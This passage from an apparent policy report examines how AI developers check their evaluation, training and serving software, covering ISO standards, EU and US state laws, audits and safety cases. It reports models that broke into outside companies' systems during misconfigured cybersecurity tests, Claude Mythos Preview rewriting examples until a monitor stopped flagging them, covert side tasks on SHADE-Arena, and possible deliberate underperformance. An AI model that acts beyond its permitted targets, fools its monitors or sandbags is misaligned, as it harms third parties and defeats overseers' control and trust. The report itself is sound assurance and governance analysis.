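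Anthropic found these incidents on 24 July, about three months after the earliest one in April. Neither company had noticed the open connection, nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached. Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August it found those transcripts, which contained a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

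Other customers of Irregular had the same problem. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's case, disclosed on 5 August, to a configuration error. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson saying that Irregular had inadvertently allowed the model onto the internet. Google has confirmed that its Gemini model breached three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026). A fault at one supplier can therefore affect several developers at once. Under tool-qualification rules, each developer, as the user, would have had to do its own check of the test environment.

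Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and changed how it runs them. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to:

- verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed
- confirm that each task has a solution
- state which systems are in scope
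- monitor runs as they happen, and stop any that go out of scope

Anthropic follows the same rules internally. It had also found wrong settings in its own test environments, but none had led to a breach of outside systems.

Reading a sample of transcripts would have been a poor way to find the open connection. Only six of the 141,006 runs led to the first three incidents, so a random sample of 100 would have had about a 0.4% chance of including any of them. A small program could have checked the connection in seconds. It would run inside the test environment and try to contact a server the tester owns on the open internet, by name, by IP address and through any software-download service. The evaluation would begin only if every attempt failed and the outside server recorded no contact.

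This check would not have prevented OpenAI's incident. Reuters reports that the route to the internet was a previously unknown vulnerability. Testers need stronger isolation and live monitoring to guard against such vulnerabilities.

### Checking the checker

If a program that looks for open connections is broken, it will report that every environment is sealed. The tester can check for this by opening a connection on purpose and confirming that the program raises an alarm. Engineers call such a deliberate error a seeded fault.

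SWE-bench does a basic form of this by requiring its tests to fail on the original code and pass on the project's own fix. This check can't find the flaws that OpenAI's audits found, because the project's own fix will pass even an overly strict test. Someone who has read only the description could write a second correct solution, and if the harness rejects it, the tests are too strict. The benchmark's developers could also submit an incomplete fix, and if the harness accepts it, the tests are too lenient.

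The number of seeded faults limits what a perfect result can prove. If a harness catches all 30 seeded faults, it could still miss up to 9.5% of similar faults, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% at the same confidence requires catching 59 out of 59. The same limit applies to Anthropic's search for incidents. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for a closer look, and found the four known incidents again but no others as severe. Finding all four is some evidence that the search works, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

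The seeded faults also have to resemble the faults that matter. Anthropic's training monitor caught about 90% of known examples of cheating in the first part of a test. In the second part, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor reliably caught. After a single rewrite, the monitor still rated all of them as severe. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, the monitor no longer rated about 40% of them as severe. Anthropic considers the 50-edit condition unrealistically hard, since it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

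Anthropic also tested its newer monitors on the real incidents. Its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a set of monitors that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed one of the three main incidents. OpenAI's audits tested the benchmarks themselves by reviewing the questions, and Cursor's experiment did so by closing a known shortcut.

Testers can check whether the harness has changed by running a reference model with a known score alongside each new model, keeping the reference model's weights and settings fixed. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 runs, so this would roughly double the work. It takes less work to store the reference model's old answers and have the harness score them again. The answers are the same, so the new scores should match the old ones exactly. However, this checks only the scoring and would miss a fault in how the harness presents tasks, such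 as the discarded reasoning in ARC-AGI-3.

A reference model is most useful when the new model's result is zero, because a broken detector would also produce a zero. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol did 48% of the time, so the test can detect the behavior. OpenAI says that Sol ran without its production safeguards but doesn't say in the same passage whether Astra did too. If the settings differed, the comparison would be weaker.

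Every published score also needs a record of the harness version and settings that produced it. ARC Prize now labels the harness for each result, and METR keeps a dated list of updates that includes the March correction. A second team can then use the record to repeat the evaluation, preferably with its own scoring code.

### How large an error would have changed a release

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of customers and judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The judgement combines how likely the model is to attempt something harmful with how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic used tests of covert ability for both estimates.

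One of these tests, SHADE-Arena, gives the model a secret side task and measures how often the model completes it without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long reasoning, the rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%, which Anthropic still considered low. The table shows what the true rate would have been if the harness had understated it by as much as other evaluation problems distorted results.

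| Assumed size of the error | True rate |
|---|---|
| 20%, the largest effect of METR's penalty | 4.8% |
| 34.1% of tasks can never count as a success, as if broken like those in SWE-bench Pro | 5.8% |
| A factor of 2.9, from the two ARC-AGI-3 settings | 11% |
| A factor of 5.9, from vLLM's faults with Kimi K2 | 22% |

An error like METR's would almost certainly not have changed Anthropic's judgement. A rate of 22% would have been hard to call low, though Anthropic also relied on other evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its monitoring of training. Anthropic doesn't say what rate would have changed its judgement. If the limit had been 10%, the true rate would have reached it only if the harness had missed 62% of the successes.

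Anthropic checked for some errors of this kind by trying to find better prompts and by testing a version of the model that refused fewer harmful requests. Neither raised the rate. Anthropic acknowledges that the test may be unrealistically hard because the secret task appears in the prompt, which may make the model more likely to reveal it. It also couldn't rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

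A faulty monitor could have caused a much larger error. If it raised an alarm on every transcript, the measured rate would be zero no matter how skilled the model was. A tester could check for this by giving the monitor transcripts with no secret task and counting the false alarms.

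## What management standards and AI laws require of training and serving software

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets the new laws on frontier AI. It serves as the company's safety framework under California law and as a public summary of its framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of people, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI lists ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, among the influences on its approach.

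OpenAI's framework describes its evaluations at some length. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model may have reached a new tier of risk. It then considers evidence from experts and outside evaluators, as well as "the methodological robustness of evaluation results". But the framework doesn't explain how OpenAI checks the evaluation software, and it contains nothing about checking that the training code, reward pipeline or serving stack works correctly.

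The security chapter is far more specific. OpenAI lists four ISO standards that its security programme follows, and backs up its security controls with penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), vulnerability scans, outside audits and certification. It could describe similar evidence for its reward code, such as a test that would have caught the reversed sign in 2019. OpenAI may test this code without describing the tests here, since the framework covers baseline legal requirements. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls an older document, the Preparedness Framework, the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

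A software fault could still lead OpenAI to reassess a model's risk under the new framework. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that the reasoning has been "materially undermined", it reassesses the risk and updates its report on the model. A harness that had rejected correct solutions on a hacking test could meet that condition, but only after somebody had found the fault. OpenAI may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. It isn't clear that a new version of the serving code, running the same weights, would lead to either a reassessment or these lighter evaluations.

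### The controls in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 under the title *Information technology*, applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI. It sets requirements for the management system, which is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must assess its risks and choose controls, which are measures that reduce or maintain a risk. It must then write a statement of applicability that lists the controls it needs and justifies including or excluding each one.

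An annex lists controls to choose from. GSDC's *Certified ISO 42001:2023 Lead Auditor Book of Knowledge*, a training manual that reproduces much of the standard, includes the four most directly relevant to training and serving software. The last column of the table gives invented examples of what would probably satisfy each control.

| Control | What the organisation must do | Example for a serving stack |
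|---|---|---|
| Tooling resources | Document information about the tools it uses for the AI system | An entry naming the compiler, its version and its purpose |
| Verification and validation | Define and document measures, and specify criteria for their use | A rule that every release must pass a benchmark |
| Deployment | Document a plan and make sure the system meets appropriate requirements first | A signed checklist for each release |
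| Operation and monitoring | Define and document what operation needs, including monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Records of speed, errors and complaints |

The guidance for the tooling control mentions optimisation methods, evaluation methods, and the software and hardware used for development and deployment, so the documentation should include compilers, reward models and evaluation harnesses. However, the control only requires the organisation to document its tools, not to show that they work. The verification control comes closer to requiring such evidence, but it concerns the AI system, and the organisation chooses the measures. A developer might decide that testing the finished model is enough, although the faults in this history cast doubt on that.

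The standard also requires organisations to control planned changes, review the effects of unintended ones, and control relevant products and services from suppliers. The supplier rule would apply to the cybersecurity tests that Irregular ran with an open internet connection, although an organisation could meet it with a contract and a questionnaire. ISO/IEC states that the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes". *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the standard "light on detail".

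### A certified process and a working tool

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found that a company's management system meets the standard. Suppose the company's procedure requires every change to the serving code to score at least 80% on a benchmark. The auditor picks ten recent changes, finds a test record with a passing score for each, and interviews the engineers who signed the records, and the company passes this part of the audit. All ten changes could still have a fault that sometimes makes the serving code lose the most probable token, if the benchmark can't detect it.

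Tool qualification would instead require test results for the top-k operation itself, with the exact compiler version, settings and chips that Anthropic uses. Good management records can show that someone ran a test, but the test must also be able to find the fault.

The two kinds of assurance overlap. ISO 26262 accepts an evaluation of a tool's development process as one of its four qualification methods. Auditors of management systems can run tests, and GSDC advises them to sample a system's outputs and try specific scenarios, including unusual inputs. But a general audit also covers policies, staff, data and suppliers, so auditors will rarely have time to examine one operation inside a compiler.

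Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, seven months before the three serving faults. A company can meet every requirement of the standard and still deploy a faulty optimisation, so the faults don't show that the auditors made a mistake.

One clause of the standard might have helped, because it requires an organisation that finds a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) to determine the cause, look for similar problems, and review whether its correction worked. ISO/IEC defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", which would cover any engineer's expectation that the program picks the most probable token at temperature zero. A thorough review of Anthropic's August 2025 rewrite could have exposed the compiler fault before its engineers removed the workaround from December 2024. But the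 company decides how thorough such a review should be.

OpenAI also cites the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST has published a table that matches the framework's items with a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001. One item calls for details of the tools used in testing, and another calls for an evaluation of how effective the testing metrics and processes are. Seeding faults would be a natural way to do that evaluation. NIST matches the second item with the standard's controls on verification and monitoring, but those controls, as worded, don't require a company to test its tests.

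### Life-cycle and safety standards

ISO/IEC 42001's guidance refers readers to ISO/IEC 5338 for the processes in an AI system's life cycle. That standard builds on older systems and software engineering standards, which include verification and configuration management (tracking versions and changes). It adds processes for acquiring knowledge, preparing data, and continuous validation (checking that a model still performs acceptably while it is in use). A team could use continuous validation to compare the top-k result with a separate calculation on the live system, but it could also monitor only average accuracy and miss the fault. ISO/IEC 5338 has no equivalent of a tool confidence level, so it doesn't require teams to examine more closely the tools whose errors would go unnoticed.

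The car industry's standard for AI is much closer to tool qualification. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 to AI inside vehicles. Clause 15 covers confidence in AI development frameworks, such as PyTorch, and in other software tools used to develop a model. It deals separately with frameworks, tools that support the rest of the safety life cycle, and principles for training and evaluating a model from data.

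Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800* says that the tool-confidence principles of ISO 26262 apply directly. Validas sells tool-qualification services, so it benefits from a broad reading, but this reading fits the clause's title and the specification's purpose of extending ISO 26262. Under this reading, a team would grade PyTorch for tool impact and error detection, along with programs that label data, simulate roads or test the network.

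However, a frontier developer can't adopt ISO/PAS 8800 as it stands. ISO's summary of the scope (2024) excludes AI elements that aren't part of a vehicle, although developers in other fields may use the document as a reference if they have no guidance of their own. The document also gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, so it leaves out reward models, language models used as graders, and Anthropic's automated code reviewer, which are some of the hardest tools to check in a frontier developer's pipeline.

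ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives general guidance on AI in safety functions in any industry, including on confidence in AI development frameworks. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing safety standards apply to it. Those standards are sufficient for Class I but not for Class III, even with additional known methods, and a frontier model would presumably fall into Class III. ISO and IEC set out to turn this guidance into requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that was still a draft in 2025. The specification is meant for safety functions, such as stopping a machine when a person comes too close, so a developer of a general chatbot could still reasonably say that it doesn't apply.

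### European duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested each model, including the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise. A developer therefore has to describe its intended reward, but it doesn't have to show that its code computes that reward. If a bug reversed the reward's sign and the developer didn't notice, its documentation would misstate what the model was trained to optimise.

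The Act places further duties on developers of models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is one. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The reference to tools gives a regulator some basis for asking whether a harness works, although the Act doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

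The code of practice, which companies may sign as a way of showing compliance, explains more about evaluations. They must be scientifically rigorous and have three qualities:

- internal validity, so that the results aren't a product of mistakes in the method
- external validity, so that they hold outside the test
- reproducibility

Developers also have to draw out a model's full abilities. These requirements apply to several of the faults in evaluation software. A hidden test that rejects correct solutions makes a result internally invalid, and a harness that discards the model's reasoning between moves may lead developers to underestimate what an attacker could do with the model. The code doesn't specify how developers should check the harness, and it has no similarly detailed requirements for training or serving software.

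Europe is also writing standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Companies that follow them will be legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), criticises existing international standards for focusing on the organisation and calls for standards that also address the product. The Commission's *General FAQ* likewise states that ISO/IEC 42001 isn't aligned with the quality management system the Act requires.

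The Commission's request for these standards leaves out the duties on general-purpose models, but the standards should apply to high-risk systems that contain such a model. A recruitment company that uses Claude, for example, might have to show that its product is accurate, and might ask Anthropic for evidence about the serving stack. Requirements for tools could then reach frontier developers through their customers.

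### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must explain in the framework how they incorporate national and international standards, which may be one reason OpenAI cites ISO/IEC 42001. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from specific causes, such as expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

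A developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by theft of the weights or loss of control, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A fault in training or serving software counts only if it leads to one of these outcomes.

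SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could give developers a reason to test their tools. Suppose a company claims that it can detect dangerous plans because it never trained its model on the reasoning text, and a leak in the reward code shows that the claim was false. The company could more easily defend the statement as reasonable if it had tested the reward code in every environment than if it had relied on a general policy.

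New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. How much such an audit could find depends on the auditor's standard. If the standard is the company's own framework, and that framework doesn't include compiler checks, an unchecked compiler isn't a violation. An auditor who also had to judge whether the framework was adequate could object to the omission.

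These state laws may become a model for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal system that would codify recent and pending state laws, including the three from California, New York and Illinois.

### The top-k fault under each instrument

The compiler fault in Claude's serving code is a useful test case because it was a plain implementation error in a tool. Most of the laws were not in force in August 2025, so the table is written as if all of them had applied. It is also based on the assumption that the fault caused no serious harm, and none is publicly known.

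| Instrument | Would the fault have been a breach? | Would Anthropic have had to report it to an authority? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if Anthropic had failed to follow its procedures or correct the problem properly | No |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Only if Anthropic had claimed to follow the standard and skipped a process | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No, because Claude was not part of a vehicle | No |
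| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably not | No |
| California's SB 53 | Not unless Anthropic's framework had promised a check that it failed to carry out | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | No |

The laws might not have covered Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model in which Anthropic confirmed the fault. Outsiders don't know whether its training used enough computing power to meet the thresholds, which are 10²⁶ operations in California and 10²⁵ in Europe.

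Suppose the fault had occurred while a hospital was using Claude to copy drug doses into patients' records. The serving code dropped the correct token, "5", and picked "50", so a patient received ten times the intended dose and became seriously ill. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly causes serious harm to a person's health. If the model was classed as having systemic risk, its developer would have to report the incident. Under the code of practice, it would have 15 days to do so from when it learned that its model was involved.

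In California, the same injury would probably not be reportable, because nobody stole the weights and the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. Even injuries to 60 patients might not be reportable, because the conduct listed in the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include copying a wrong dose into a record.

The European duty also depends on someone tracing the injury to the model. The fault appeared only at some batch sizes, so the hospital would probably get the right dose if it repeated the request. Staff might blame a typing error, or assume that language models sometimes get numbers wrong. Incident reporting works best when people can see the harm and connect it to its cause, so it is poorly suited to silent errors.

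More dramatic software failures can also fall below California's threshold. The models that broke into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests caused far less than $1 billion in reported damage. The European code is broader here because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. The regulator would have to decide whether these break-ins were serious enough.

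### Leaving the detail to developers or naming it

Developers have good reasons to want these choices left to them, because they know which parts of their software are fragile and they change it constantly. A rule written after Anthropic's 2025 postmortem might have required a test of the top-k operation, but the company's next published faults were in Claude Code's settings, handling of idle sessions and word limits. A rule that required formal approval of each compiler version could also delay repairs. Anthropic replaced the approximate top-k operation with an exact one within weeks, and requiring permission first would not have benefited anyone.

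ISO/PAS 8800 states that AI's many uses and rapid progress make detailed requirements impossible, so it concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project. Even so, ISO already lists it for revision. The JRC warns that too many requirements would be "highly counterproductive", especially if they are abstract. It also reports that work on the European standards has been slower than expected.

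The same centre also argues that standards need clear, explicit criteria, and notes that a document containing only recommendations can't support a presumption of conformity. OpenAI's framework shows the effect of uneven rules. Security has detailed standards and established audits, and OpenAI reports the evidence in detail. The framework doesn't mention how the company checks its frontier training code, for which no comparable standard exists.

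California's law may even discourage companies from filling the gap themselves, because it penalises a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework. A company that promised to test every reward environment would risk a penalty if one team forgot, while it would be much harder to show that a competitor had broken a vaguer promise to use appropriate evaluations. If every developer had the same duty, being specific would no longer add legal risk.

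The pace of change is a strong argument against a list of approved tools or tests, but a much weaker one against a duty to find out which tools matter. ISO 26262 requires carmakers to ask what a tool could get wrong and what would catch the error, and to produce evidence when the answer isn't good enough, but it has never named a compiler they must use. A law could require the same of frontier developers in a few sentences, leave the choice of tests to them, and have them repeat the assessment when they change a tool or start to rely on it in a new way. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to write down why it was safe to remove the December workaround. Regulators would still need enough access and expertise to judge the answers, and a summary on a company's website would not give them that.

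## Proposals for audits and safety cases that cover the training process

Independent auditors could supply some of the access and expertise that regulators lack. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts inspect the companies that build the most capable models. The auditors would use non-public information to check a company's safety and security claims, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Some contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, such as METR and UL Solutions, which could gain from more auditing.

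The proposal covers whole companies because a good test result for one part can lead to a wrong conclusion about the rest, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor who tested Claude's weights on a reference machine in August 2025 would have found nothing wrong while Anthropic's servers were giving customers bad answers.

### Four levels of assurance

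Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions of the levels. Its example is a company's rule that graders must not receive a model's reasoning text.

| Level | What the audit involves | What the auditor could probably learn about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system. | The rule exists, and the company's own tests support it |
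| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Whether the rule holds in code and grader inputs that the auditor selects |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller range of systems and processes | Whether it holds in every environment, including those for internal models |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Whether the code and logs on display are the ones from the real training run |

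They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet.

Auditors would get access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use and governance, and staff, in proportion to the audit's scope and level. Access to "training processes" could mean access to the reward pipeline's source code or only to a description of the pipeline. A description would probably not have revealed the leak of reasoning text at Anthropic. Interviews wouldn't have helped much either, since the engineers presumably believed that the graders weren't receiving that text.

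The levels largely measure how far an auditor has to trust the company. But even an honest company will give the auditor wrong information if it hasn't noticed an error. An AAL-1 audit would probably have missed the leak for this reason. An AAL-2 audit could have found it if the auditor had looked at what the graders received, and this would not have required a way to detect lies.

Who chooses the sample also matters. Suppose a company has 100 training environments and eight of them leak reasoning text. An auditor who inspects ten at random has a 42% chance of missing all eight, and inspecting 30 cuts that to 5%. If the company instead chooses the ten environments it has maintained most carefully, the auditor may have almost no chance of finding a leak. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria, not just approve methods the company selected.

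Software changes so often that an audit can be out of date within days. Under the proposal, auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. For example, a finding about Claude's serving code could have assumed that the December 2024 workaround was in place, and it would then have lapsed when the workaround was removed. Brundage and colleagues also call for continuous automated monitoring of API behaviour and configuration changes, which would cover part of the serving stack.

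The proposal can therefore cover the software, at least at AAL-2 and above. But the levels apply to the audit as a whole, and a frontier company runs far more programs than an auditor could examine. To choose which ones to examine, the auditor would need something like the carmakers' tool classification.

### Safety cases that begin before training

An auditor checks a company's claims, and a safety case sets out those claims and explains why the evidence supports them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They argue that recent work on frontier AI uses the term but leaves out much of the method's substance.

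Feakins and colleagues mainly object to when AI developers make safety cases. Most safety cases for frontier AI justify releasing a finished model, whereas engineers in other industries start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. The paper's example is aerospace engines. Engineers test how propellers withstand bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development, and getting through tests without crashing would not be enough. This directly challenges the argument that a developer can rely on testing the finished model.

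The complaint is a little harsh on some of the work it criticizes. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) want developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they count training and fine-tuning as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper briefly discusses the whole life of a system, but object that the field has said little in detail about the stages before deployment.

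Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) describes a hypothetical model so capable that its developers can't rule out that it could deliberately underperform on tests or undermine their monitoring. A good test result would be weak evidence about such a model, so the developers would have more reason to find out what its training had rewarded.

Feakins and colleagues also object to gaps in the reasoning. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This gap matters for evaluation software because, if a model scores zero on a hacking test, somebody has to argue both that the model lacks the skill and that the harness would have recorded a success.

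They also question the narrow range of harms. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which would leave out most harm from sycophancy. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that threshold, and who decides.

Their alternative starts with a list of hazards. The developer removes each hazard if possible, and otherwise makes the harm less likely or less severe. It records the remaining risk and names the person who accepts it. Under British safety regulation, companies must reduce risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. In the safety case, the developer then explains how this work supports the claim that the system is acceptably safe.

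Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case for two hazards, a model that conceals its aims and a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, the case covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. In the weapons example, the developer can't remove all dangerous knowledge from the training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because this method is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk, which may include the extra sycophancy that training on human feedback can cause.

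Each of these controls depends on software. Suppose a developer uses a program to filter weapons research out of the training data, and a bug makes it skip every file above a certain size without reporting an error. The safety case lists the filter as a control, and the decision to use it was sound, but much of the dangerous text is still in the data. Tests of the finished model would at least be run on a model trained on that data. Evidence from development therefore strengthens a safety case only if the developer can also show that the tools worked.

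The paper doesn't discuss how to show this. It cites ISO 26262 for its safety integrity levels and as an example of the kind of standard that frontier AI lacks, but doesn't mention the standard's rules on tools. Those rules would fit the proposal easily, because they were written for products whose makers already build safety cases.

### OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning

On 28 September 2026, shortly after pausing training of its most capable models, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally be a full safety case. OpenAI describes that as a goal to work towards, because new behaviour emerges as models improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

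The guidelines have three technical parts, which correspond roughly to three claims. The first is that training doesn't reward the model for misbehaving, the second is that the model can't escape its test environment, and the third is that monitors will notice misbehaviour in time to stop it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes some of the evidence OpenAI has in mind:

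- For training, AI agents and people review the datasets, and graders penalise models that exploit flaws in a task. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought.
- For containment, developers use models from partway through training to attack the sandboxes (the isolated environments where models run) and the systems that host them.
- For monitoring, live monitors alert a person on call and can automatically pause a run. Developers keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite.

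These guidelines go further into the software than the other two proposals, since reviewers would have to examine graders, training environments and sandboxes. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the pipeline should also make it easy to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading. If OpenAI discovered that a grader was unreliable, it could then identify the runs that grader had scored. Aviation engineers similarly trace what a change has affected.

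However, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not cover a bug in pretraining or the faults in Claude's serving stack. They also concentrate on misaligned behaviour, so an arithmetic error that made a model slightly worse at chemistry could go unnoticed under all three parts.

The rule about graders isn't evidence in itself, because some reasoning text leaked into OpenAI's rewards when the company was already trying to keep it out. OpenAI also has a strong reason to check. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It adds that effective monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions.

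### A fragment of a safety case

One claim in such a case might be that the reward code received only permitted inputs. The following invented fragment shows how a developer could support that claim for a single training run. "Reward code" here means everything that contributed to a score, including language-model graders. "Permitted inputs" means the items on a written list for each environment, such as the task, the finished answer and test results.

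| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The lists of permitted inputs are right | The people who rely on the reasoning text have reviewed and signed each list | A list allows a summary that repeats the reasoning |
| 2. The inventory includes every program that scored the run | Every reward in the log carries the name of a program on the inventory | A team adds a grader that writes its rewards under another program's name |
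| 3. Each program received only what its list permits | The team plants random strings in the reasoning and searches for them in the graders' inputs. It also changes the reasoning and recomputes the rewards. | The leak happens only under conditions that the tests didn't include |
| 4. The team tested the code that ran | The test results and the run log contain the same digital fingerprint of the code | Somebody changes a setting that the fingerprint doesn't cover |
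| 5. The search program would find a leak | The team creates a leak on purpose in a copy of the pipeline, and the program reports it | A real leak takes a different form |

If the lists are correct, the inventory is complete, every program in it complied with its list in the tests, and the same code ran in training, then the reward code very probably received only permitted inputs. The fifth sub-claim is included because the third relies on a program to find leaks.

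The need for evidence about tools is clearest at that point. The search program is a verification tool, and nobody will look further if it reports no problems. In automotive development it would be rated TCL3, and the deliberate leak is a small validation test for it. The fingerprints in the fourth row matter too, because validating one version provides little evidence about another.

The planted strings would not require much computing. As with seeded faults, 59 clean results rule out a rate above 5% at 95% confidence. Testing each of 400 environments to that standard takes 23,600 marked episodes in total, and software can search them all.

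The inventory is the weakest point, because all the other tests cover only the programs that somebody listed, and many groups may be adding environments during the run. The developer could strengthen it by making the training program reject any reward that doesn't come from a registered and tested grader, so that an unlisted grader would have no effect on the weights. The program that enforces this rule would then become the tool most worth qualifying, because a fault in it could invalidate the rest of the argument.

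A reviewer should also not treat a conclusion as certain because its five sub-claims are well supported. If the reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five hold is between 75% and 95%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. Extra effort would be better spent on the inventory than on planting another 20,000 strings.

### Objections and the replies to them

A company could produce all this documentation without becoming any safer. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety", a term from the official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan. Published safety policies already give some reason to worry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers and found their commitments so vague that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor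 would score 54%, three times the current median.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case becomes a formality when it is separate from the daily management of risk, so developers should build it from hazard logs and decisions made during development. Brundage and colleagues want an official body to audit the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, much as an American board oversees the firms that audit public companies. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI uses an internal process in which another employee must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, and the training team must respond. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one can veto the run.

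A veto helps only if somebody is willing to use it. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's managers chose good metrics over the doubts of expert testers. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. The planted strings offer some protection against compliance that exists only on paper for the reward-input claim, because an outsider can repeat the test and get a clear result.

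There may also be too few people who can do this work. An auditor of training software has to understand distributed computing, reinforcement learning and safety assurance, and many people with those skills already work for the companies under audit. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different specialities, and would let auditing firms form consortia or hire subcontractors when they lack an expert. They would also require a waiting period for people moving between auditing and industry, which would protect independence but worsen the shortage in the short term. Feakins and colleagues ask for closer collaboration between safety engineers and AI researchers, which could widen the pool. Nonprofits already have some capacity. After reviewing OpenAI's evidence on reward inputs, Redwood Research invited other frontier companies to send similar documents.

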